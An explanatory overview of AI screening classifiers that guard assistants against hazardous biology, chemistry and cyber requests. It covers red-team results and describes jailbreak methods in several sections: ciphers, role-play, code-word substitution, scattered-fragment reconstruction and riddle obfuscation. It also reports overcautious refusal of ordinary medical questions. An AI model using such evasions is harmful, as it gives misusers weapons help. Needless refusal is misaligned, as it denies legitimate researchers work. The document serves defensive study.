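# Using a trusted AI to screen requests for dangerous information made to other AI systems

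## What a screening AI is and the problem it is meant to solve

A screening AI, also called a screening model or screener, is a separate AI system that checks what people ask an AI assistant (the assistant model), what the assistant answers, or both, and can stop or redirect the exchange. Developers run screeners because their most capable assistants can supply hazardous information, which is information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or a working cyberattack. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, runs such checks on every request to Claude Fable, a family of highly capable assistants, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

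Requests are hard to check because legitimate researchers and people who intend harm can ask for the same information. To develop captopril, which treats high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in humans, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A user who asks an assistant which components of a venom have that effect and how to separate them might be a pharmacologist looking for the next blood pressure drug or someone who wants a poison. Both could use identical wording, and the correct answer could be the same. Live vaccines raise the same problem, since making one means growing the pathogen it protects against.

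Requests like this are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The text alone does not show which purpose the sender has in mind (their intent). Asking people to state their intent is of limited help. Anthropic warns that sophisticated misusers know how to exploit the ambiguity and make a dangerous task look like routine research.

### Uplift, or what the assistant adds

Captopril's origin in snake venom has been in textbooks for decades, so an assistant that repeats the story gives a poisoner almost no help. Developers worry about uplift, the help a model gives a misuser beyond what other available sources would give. Uplift shrinks as those other sources improve. In a draft scale for rating security failures, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw then, when (the example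 assumes) no other tool could, would have given attackers substantial uplift, but a model that finds it today gives them none because every scanner already detects it.

Measuring uplift means comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. However, writing a plan is much easier than producing a weapon, and a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory found no uplift. That pilot had little chance of detecting any, because it had only eight participants and fairly basic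 tasks, on which the internet-only group did surprisingly well.

The safety report that Anthropic published with its Mythos 5.2 model in November 2026 provides more recent figures. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that report, quotes the results of an exercise on demanding biology tasks. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the less capable Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz thinks this release is unlikely to have crossed a dangerous line, but doubts that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a model that does. If that is right, the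 case for screening has to rest partly on precaution, because the danger demonstrated so far is modest.

### Why training the assistant to refuse was not enough

Developers train assistant models to decline harmful requests, and a screener would be redundant if that training held. But a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model or its safeguards fail, can get past it. The worst kind is the universal jailbreak, which works across many requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this kind matters most because a non-expert attempting a complex scientific process has many questions, needs detailed answers to nearly all of them, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Such a person gets much further with a technique that reliably gets answers to all their questions than with a single slip by the assistant.

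In an automated test from early 2025, Sharma and colleagues tried to get an AI assistant to answer chemical-weapons questions, using a kind of jailbreak they had kept out of the screeners' training. The assistant alone refused only 14% of the attempts. When screeners checked its inputs and outputs, the system refused over 95%.

That 14% figure is now old and should not be taken to describe current assistants. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while refusing fewer harmless ones. It also reports gains in cases where the danger lies in the context and no single request states it. OpenAI still combined Astra's better-trained refusals with additional protections against misuse, monitoring that can stop activity under way, and narrower access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

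A second weakness, which does not depend on clever attackers, is that a model can recognise a hazard in one answer and ignore it in the next. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) tested 22 models on chemical compounds and found that a model that mentioned a compound's regulatory status when identifying it did not reliably decline to give operational help with it in a separate task.

A separate screener has advantages that refusal training cannot easily provide. It is a second barrier, so an attacker has to get past both the assistant and the screener with the same input. Its job is narrower, since it produces a verdict and never has to be helpful to the user. It can check an answer as the assistant writes it and cut it off partway. The developer can also change the screener without rebuilding the assistant. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic narrowed what Fable 5 blocks in biology by rewriting the screener's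 rules and retraining it on them.

How separate the screener is from the assistant varies, however. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a design in which the first check on each exchange reads the assistant's internal computations, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger, external model. Adding a screener also doesn't fix every fault of the assistant. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act on tasks, found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. A task containing flagged keywords could be refused while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file went through. Filters run by the model providers accounted for many of those refusals, so the criticism applies to screeners at least as much as to the assistants behind them.

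### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most screeners are classifiers, models that assign an input to a category, in this case "allow" or "flag". The classifier scores how likely each input is to be harmful, and the system flags anything above a chosen threshold. A screener can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless request, called a false positive, or let a harmful one through, called a false negative or miss. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

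Developers can also deliberately block requests that are probably fine so that fewer dangerous ones slip past. Anthropic calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Fable 5 had an unusually large margin at its launch in June 2026, when the classifiers blocked almost all biology. The August revision cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's own testing, but the classifiers still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. A drug researcher who asked the venom question would probably still not get an answer from Fable 5. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse biological questions, describes many existing safeguards as either refusing broad categories of biology or being permissive enough to risk releasing the information most useful for misuse.

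### Three meanings of "trusted"

People who propose a "trusted" AI for this work can mean quite different things by the word.

Security engineers trust a screener that is hard to fool. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The source for this quotation is Anthropic, whose own product was being tested. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing, and that preventing such jailbreaks completely is likely impossible.

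Users also have reason to care whether the screener follows its stated rules, blocking what its operator said it would block and nothing else. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) raised doubts about this. Fable 5 refused preclinical anatomy and physiology questions that medical students routinely face, and it refused to diagnose standard inherited metabolic diseases from lists of symptoms. The study concluded that either the classifier was acting well outside its documented scope or an undocumented safeguard was active, and that outside testing could not show which.

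Anthropic's disclosed policy could explain most of this. The company said in its launch announcement that, for now, most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to a weaker model. Developers who use Fable through its programming interface have to turn on that rerouting themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request stops, which looks like a refusal. The study also compared its refusal rates with the company's figure of under 5% of sessions, but that figure is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about metabolic disease. The episode is weak evidence of a hidden safeguard, but it does show how hard it is for an outsider to check a screener against its rules when the operator describes them by their purpose in one place and by their actual breadth in another.

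The remaining sense of trust is consent, meaning that people may accept a screener's authority over their requests even when it decides against them, much as players accept a referee's. Technical quality does not guarantee this acceptance. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that refusal rates varied widely between providers and took this as a sign that there is no agreement on how much research value is worth giving up for safety. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company when it revised its biology rules, but the biologists whose work the screener reroutes did not choose those rules. A near-total block on biology, like the one at Fable 5's launch, could do well on the first two kinds of trust because it is simple to state and leaves an attacker few gaps, but working biologists would still have good reason to reject it.

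### What a screen can judge, and what it can do

The most obvious thing to check is the request, which in practice includes more than the user's latest message. For the Fable models, Anthropic also checks files, search results, stored memory and anything else the assistant reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

A screener can also check the answer, which matters when a harmless-looking question draws out something dangerous. Attackers have responded by disguising answers. In one case Anthropic describes, they got the assistant to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked innocent unless it was read alongside the request that had set up the code. Newer screeners therefore examine the request and the answer together, along with the conversation so far.

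Neither the request nor the answer settles the venom case, and cybersecurity has many cases like it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity tasks into four grades:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing a working exploit for a software flaw
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find
- benign uses, such as debugging.

Penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with the client's permission, develop exploits as part of their daily work. Criminals take the same technical steps, and Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A screen might therefore try to infer the person's purpose from the conversation and its context, or it might rely on the person's identity, established outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an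 identity-based arrangement in which one underlying model is released to the public as Fable, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and to approved organizations as Mythos, through verification programmes.

Once the screener reaches a verdict, the system can allow the exchange, fall back by passing the flagged request to a less capable model, or refuse. The operator can also act against the account, for instance by suspending it.

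Fallback, the least familiar of these, sends a flagged request to a weaker model. As of December 2026, biology requests flagged by Fable's screener go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. A medical student whose question is wrongly flagged therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, which makes a wide safety margin more tolerable. Fallback protects people only if the weaker model gives a misuser less help, and Opus has its own safeguards that may still block the request. Anthropic blocks some requests outright instead, such as attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning.

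Unlike the other responses, action against an account usually depends on a pattern of requests. Anthropic monitors activity across its models for signs of misuse and uses the findings to decide when to take enforcement action. Someone must therefore keep records of what people asked, or at least of what the screener flagged.

There are four competing views of how screening should work. The first is that a separate AI should check every exchange for dangerous content, regardless of who sends it. The second is that the screen should judge the person's purpose, so that a pharmacologist and a poisoner are treated differently. The third is that access should be decided before the conversation starts, by verifying who is asking. The fourth, held by critics of the other three, is that screening gives its operators too much power over what people may learn. The disagreement is largely about how often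 screens make mistakes, whom they actually stop, and how much of what people write they expose.

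## The view that a separate AI should check every exchange

Builders of universal screeners start from the fact that a provider always has the text of an exchange, though it cannot observe a user's purpose and often does not know who the user is. Checking the text therefore covers everyone, including people who lie about their purpose or have broken into someone else's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on an assistant released that September, counts both compromised accounts and approved users who stray outside their approved work as threats.

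The case for a separate screener holds even if the screener is imperfect, because a serious weapons project needs many answers. OpenAI worries more about a misuser who repeatedly gets tailored troubleshooting than about one answer that slips past one layer. In a rough calculation, Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project, because their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of ten forbidden questions. If a project has ten steps and every one needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. With twenty steps, it is about 0.004%.

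This calculation is meant as an illustration, and its weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent. An attacker can retry a failed step, and someone with a universal jailbreak gets through at every step. The calculation supports screening only to the extent that the screener prevents universal jailbreaks, which is why most of the testing described below looks for them. Anthropic's goal is limited to making any universal jailbreaks that remain in Fable 5 slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

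A second barrier also helps more if it fails on different requests from the first, which is why OpenAI trains its assistant's refusals separately from its classifiers. The check has to cover every exchange, since attackers would move to whatever the provider left unchecked. Cost is therefore a central problem, because a screener as large as the assistant could double the computing bill.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

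A screener of this kind starts from a classifier constitution, a set of plain-language rules that name categories of allowed and disallowed content. In the chemical-weapons example that Sharma and colleagues published, the disallowed categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed categories include listing common medications, describing household chemicals and explaining high-school chemistry. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could easily learn to flag chemistry in general, and the team considers explicit allowed categories essential for keeping false positives down.

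A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, because an ordinary assistant would decline to write the harmful examples. The model writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out any refusals. To add variety, the developers translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of existing attacks and have it generate new ones, including attacks that unfold over several turns. Finally, they add harmless requests from outside contractors.

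Training the classifier on invented conversations means that nobody has to collect thousands of real requests for weapons information, and the developer can regenerate the examples whenever the rules change. But the invented conversations may not resemble what a working toxicologist types. Anthropic's researchers later listed training data closer to real traffic as a likely improvement.

The 2025 system used two classifiers, each a language model retrained for the task. The input classifier judged the request and also learned to flag attempts to set up a secret code between the user and the assistant. The output classifier scored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. If a score passed the threshold, the system cut the answer off.

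A stop is irreversible, because the user never sees the rest, and the training method takes account of that. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is the classifier's estimate at token *t*, training uses the score

(1 − ω) × *p*<sub>t</sub> + ω × (the highest estimate so far)

and compares it with the correct label for the whole answer. The weight ω starts at 0, which keeps early training stable, and rises to 1 three-quarters of the way through. By then one confident false alarm early in a harmless answer counts against the classifier at every later token, much as one false alarm in use would cost the reader the rest of the answer.

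The last step is choosing thresholds for the two classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was a 0.5 percentage point increase in refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

### What the 2025 system achieved

The published results come from two versions, and combining the best figures from each would make the system look better than either version was. The first was a prototype tuned to resist jailbreaks. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for weaknesses by attacking it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No submission answered all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary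 traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it.

The second version was practical to run. It used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and rules that covered only chemical weapons. In the automated test by Sharma and colleagues described earlier, this version cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

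How often harmless requests are refused depends heavily on how much the rules cover. The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when its rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone. Even under the narrower rules, refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

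In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a screened assistant for a week. Anthropic set eight chemical-weapons questions, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get the assistant to answer them. The system held for five days. Then four participants got detailed answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and word substitution, such as writing "water" in place of the name of a nerve agent.

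The contest favoured the attackers in two ways. They could use an automated grader to check whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have patched them. Still, a few hundred volunteers competing for a top prize of $20,000 broke the design in days, and a state programme or a well-funded criminal group could spend far more.

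### Why the screener has to read both sides

Word-swapping worked because the output classifier checked each answer without the request that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack on the older design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a forbidden question through a computer program and asks the assistant to join them and respond, so the input looks like ordinary code to the input classifier. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the assistant to disguise its answer. The paper's example is a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", which stands for hydrochloric acid. The riddle looks like poetry to an output classifier that has only the reply.

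Such tricks also make the assistant less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of very hard science questions when asked normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

The researchers' remedy was the exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then checks it together with the growing answer after each batch of tokens. They gave their existing input classifier both sides of the conversation, with no special training. Once the assistant starts to reassemble a scattered question, the text often looks like the ciphers that the classifier already flags.

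Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, while one of the exchange classifier's two did so and took 100 hours. However, the exchange classifier used a larger model to check answers, which increased the compute needed for screening by half.

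### Making the check cheap

The researchers first reduced the computation needed for screening by using a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can flag too many exchanges without annoying users because it never blocks a request itself. It passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade, better underlying models and more efficient software together reduced the computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

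They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes almost no extra computation. As an assistant processes text, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. On a mid-sized open model, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

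Training the probe takes some care because the label applies to the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same innocent sentences, and a naive method would teach the probe to be half-suspicious of those sentences wherever they occur. The researchers therefore gave each position in the text a weight of

*w*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>/τ) ÷ (the sum of exp(*z*/τ) over all positions)

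where *z*<sub>t</sub> is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Positions where the probe already suspects harm dominate the training, and innocent openings hardly count. Averaging over 16 tokens stops one odd word from triggering a flag.

On recorded jailbreaks the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, though, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anyone by itself. Its mistakes also differed from the external classifier's, more than two external classifiers' mistakes differed from each other. Combining the two worked better than either alone. In the final design, a high probe score sends the exchange to the Haiku-based classifier, and the verdict depends on a blend of the scores:

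final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The paper compares the four designs as follows.

| System | Computing cost of screening (older design = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
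|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe then blended score | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the best supported of these results. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% of what the assistant itself uses. This is consistent with the new system needing 3.5% of the older system's 23.7%, or about 0.8%.

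The security figures are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two, so finding only one in the final system is little evidence that it is stronger. The three newer designs together had 8 in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate, and that difference is less easily explained by chance. However, the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions between the second and third campaigns. They also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of one for the final system may therefore partly reflect who tested it.

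The older design has a refusal rate of 0.073% in the table but 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is largely due to the two set-ups. The 0.38% figure was the rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, for classifiers with chemical-weapons rules and fairly loose limits on false positives. The 0.073% figure comes from live traffic in the week after deployment, for a rebuilt version with different models, rules on all four kinds of weapon and thresholds set to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. So the 87% fall in refusals that Anthropic advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is not a like-for-like comparison. Within the table the fall is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

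### One request through the cascade

Suppose a pharmacologist asks which components of a venom make blood pressure crash and how to separate them. As the assistant processes the question and begins to answer, the probe scores each token and keeps a running average. Discussion of isolating toxins raises the average, which may cross the threshold for a second check. About 5.5% of traffic crosses that threshold.

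The Haiku-based classifier now reads the question together with the answer so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system flags any final score above zero. The probe gives 1.2, and the classifier, which recognises the exchange as ordinary drug research, gives −2.0. The final score is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × (−2.0) = −0.24, so the answer continues.

The checks continue, so if the user then asks how to poison someone without leaving a trace, the scores might rise to 2.0 and 1.5. The final score would then be about 1.8, and the system would stop the answer. Of 10,000 queries, about 550 would get the second check and about 5 would be refused, so the system would block fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe flags.

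The cascade costs less to run and is harder to bypass than its predecessors, but it still screens content, so a poisoner who asked only the pharmacologist's question would get the same answer. If a developer finds that unacceptable and has only a content screen, it has to block the question for everyone.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic largely chose to block such questions when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it expanded the block because well-resourced groups might now seek help with risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. Its example was a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier. Without specific training for the task, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein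 models did. This skill helps gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

At launch, Fable's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and others guarded against attempts to copy the model. The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. With these classifiers in blocking mode, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of attack tasks, although the testers did not try to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. However, single requests are easier to block than a patient attacker's attempts over many turns.

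After a flagged request falls back to an Opus model, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back can fail because the flagged request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic advises users to edit it first. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

At launch, Opus 4.8 took all the flagged requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the current system, in which the fallback depends on the model and the subject. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's and falls back to Opus 5. Opus 5 has narrower ones, because Anthropic judges it less capable of the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm, and it answers biology questions without falling back. For offensive hacking, both models fall back to Opus 4.8.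 The principle is that more dangerous models should have broader screens, and a question too sensitive for one model should go to the next less capable one. Anthropic therefore has to reassess every model in the system as testers learn more about what each can do.

Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attempts to probe the safeguards. It does this in the fields where it says false positives are rarest. A researcher whose request is wrongly blocked in one of those fields still pays for it.

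### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra also works in two stages. The first is a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm. Conversations on these topics go to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to work out which category of a written threat taxonomy, if any, the assistant's response belongs to. The system blocks responses in the high-risk categories.

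Judging a conversation's topic is easier than judging its harm, so a model that uses little compute can do it reliably, and every on-topic conversation gets a careful reading. The drawback is that this includes a lot of innocent biology homework. The model may also miss disguised requests, such as a conversation about "food flavorings" that it doesn't recognize as chemistry. OpenAI's newer first-tier classifiers partly rely on Astra's own activations, which should help because Astra has to work out what the code words mean in order to answer.

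In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor for signs that Astra is about to produce something harmful. If they find any, they pause the text on the user's screen until a separate check either clears the answer or stops it. A false alarm at this stage briefly delays the answer.

The monitor deliberately blocks more than Astra is trained to refuse. In biology, that includes troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. In cybersecurity, it includes large-scale automated searches for software flaws, unless the user belongs to OpenAI's trusted access programme. Accounts that look risky get even stricter treatment. Anthropic likewise adjusts the Opus classifiers using signals about how trustworthy an account is. Both companies check every exchange, and both consider the account as well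 as the content.

The published evidence on how much the monitor catches is patchy. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, OpenAI reported 84% for the monitor on one test set, and 88% and 97% for the assistant's own training on two others. For Astra, OpenAI says the reasoning stage performs about as well as the one it used with GPT-5.5 on a test of borderline and difficult cases.

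SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran the BioTIER test on Astra with its safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. The answers it should have withheld can vary a good deal in how dangerous they are, as SecureBio pointed out about Sol. The test also counts refusals by the assistant and the monitor together, so it doesn't measure what the monitor adds. The figures apply to Astra at its September launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the models that followed in November.

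### Predicting harm instead of matching rules

Both companies' screeners compare text with written rules, so they can miss a danger that nobody wrote down. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a guardrail that would estimate consequences instead. He and his colleagues described it, under the name Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it.

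Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would answer questions by weighing the theories' predictions. To use it as a guardrail, a developer would ask it how likely a proposed action is to cause a specified harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a threshold. For a chat assistant, the action is giving the answer.

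Bengio's main concern is AI agents that pursue goals their developers never intended. A screener with its own goals might side with such an agent or deceive the people who rely on it, whereas a system that only predicts would have no motive to do either. This is a stronger kind of trust than confidence that a screener is hard to fool. It depends on whether developers can train a highly capable predictor that has no goals, which is still an open research question.

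Theories that fit the evidence equally well may disagree about danger. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Michael Cohen and others propose acting on the most alarming theory that remains plausible. They prove bounds on the true probability of harm under certain assumptions. They also test the rule in a toy gambling problem where a bad choice causes an explosion, a much simpler task than screening millions of conversations.

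The venom question would be difficult for this guardrail too. Suppose that one asker in 100,000 means harm, and that one in ten of those would cause harm only if they got the answer. The probability of harm from answering is then one in a million. That seems low enough to allow when the likely harm is a single poisoning, but perhaps not when it is a pandemic. A fixed probability threshold would treat both cases the same, so someone would have to set lower thresholds for worse harms and decide how much the answer is worth to everyone else. Good probability estimates would make those choices more explicit, but people would still have to make them.

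OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra already does part of this job. It reads an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, and it can pause the work. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. Bengio's guardrail would check each action first, which would be safer but slow the agent down.

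### Where a screener can sit

In the systems described so far, the provider (the company that runs the assistant) also runs the screener. Unless the model's weights are public, only the provider can use a probe to read the assistant's activations. The provider can also cover all its customers at once and stop an answer partway through. Covering everyone at once is a little harder when other companies also sell the model. Anthropic's August 2026 biology revision reached its own products first, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. A more basic limit is that each provider sees only its own traffic, so if someone takes half of a project to Claude and half to ChatGPT, neither company sees the whole project.

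A customer can also run a screener at its own gateway, a checkpoint between its staff or software and whichever assistants they use. It could use Meta's Llama Guard classifiers, published since 2023, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely downloadable model that applies whatever policy its operator writes. OpenAI describes Astra's safety reasoner as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. A hospital or university could write rules that suit its own work and check requests against people's roles, which an outside provider would struggle to do. But a gateway cannot lift a block that the provider imposes, and it does not stop a misuser who has a personal account or controls the gateway.

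The third possibility is an independent service that works across providers. Commercial versions exist, such as Lakera Guard, which checks text for its customers regardless of whose model they use, but customers decide whether to use these services and can stop. A service with authority over the providers themselves would be quite different. The nearest precedent is in DNA synthesis, where SecureDNA, a nonprofit, screens orders for manufacturers against a shared database of hazardous sequences. Anthropic and OpenAI bring in outsiders to test their screeners but judge live traffic themselves. An independent screener could notice a project split between two companies' assistants, but it would need to read what both companies' users write. It also couldn't use the low-compute probes unless the providers agreed to share their models' activations.

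## The view that the screen should judge a person's purpose

Content rules stop honest researchers along with attackers, as Anthropic's near-total block on biology did at Fable 5's launch. Supporters of intent-based screening want a screener to respond as a human expert would. If a stranger called a toxicologist to ask how to separate a venom's components, the toxicologist would ask what the components were for and decide how much to say after hearing the answer.

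There is evidence that assistants withhold harmless facts because they misjudge the person asking. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) collected 398 questions that sound harmful and paired each with a harmless purpose. For each question, they listed the facts an honest asker would need, leaving out anything that could help someone misuse the answer. The 14 models they tested supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of these facts when given only the question, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when also given the purpose, so the models evidently knew many of the facts they had left out.

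### Asking a model what the user wants

The simplest intent screener is a language model instructed to work out what the user actually wants. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built one called the User Intent Analyzer. They prompt the model to look past surface patterns, allow for people who fake a harmless purpose, and give reasons for its verdict. The model reads the whole conversation because a harmful aim may emerge only after several turns.

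A language model can reach different verdicts on the same borderline request from one run to the next, so the analyser takes several votes and accepts a verdict only if it leads by at least two. A vote of four to one would be enough, but after a vote of three to two the system would send the request back for another round, along with the competing reasons.

Zhao and colleagues put the analyser in front of GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, and tested it against two attack programs that keep rewriting a request until something works. Averaged over four collections of harmful requests, the attacks' success rate fell from about 89% to 61%. In a larger test on an open model, with 3,817 requests, the analyser cut the success rate of an attacker who works over many turns only from 88.7% to 86.6%. Refusals help such an attacker by showing which stories fail. Among attacks that eventually beat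 an input filter, only 12% got through on the first attempt, but all had by the fifth.

The analyser might do better with more work. Zhao and colleagues used it mainly as a comparison for their own defence, which feeds attackers convincing but useless answers, so they had little reason to perfect it. They also don't report how many harmless requests it holds, so nobody can weigh the modest gain in security against the burden on honest users.

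### Giving the screener a chemist's knowledge

Toxicologists can ask a stranger useful questions because they know the subject. *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes SciGuard, an attempt to give a screener similar knowledge. SciGuard stands between the user and a set of scientific models, such as programs that predict toxicity or plan how to make a molecule.

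A language model runs SciGuard. The model always has written safety principles and examples in its prompt, and it can search chemical databases, regulations and records of earlier interactions. It plans its response step by step, using the scientific models as needed, and can answer, ask for confirmation or refuse. For example, if a user asks whether aspirin can pass from the blood into the brain, SciGuard looks up the molecule, checks its hazards, runs a prediction program and then writes a reply.

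Jiyan He and colleagues tested SciGuard on 432 malicious queries, using GPT-4 to grade the answers for harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 5. SciGuard scored 5.00, but GPT-4 without SciGuard scored 4.89. On 60 jailbreak prompts the improvement was larger, from 4.33 to 5.00. However, a much simpler defence, which wraps each query in a reminder to behave responsibly, also scored 5.00.

SciGuard seemed to cause honest users little trouble. On 115 harmless queries, it averaged 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4 alone. None of its answers got the lowest score, the score for a refusal, so by this measure it held back no harmless requests.

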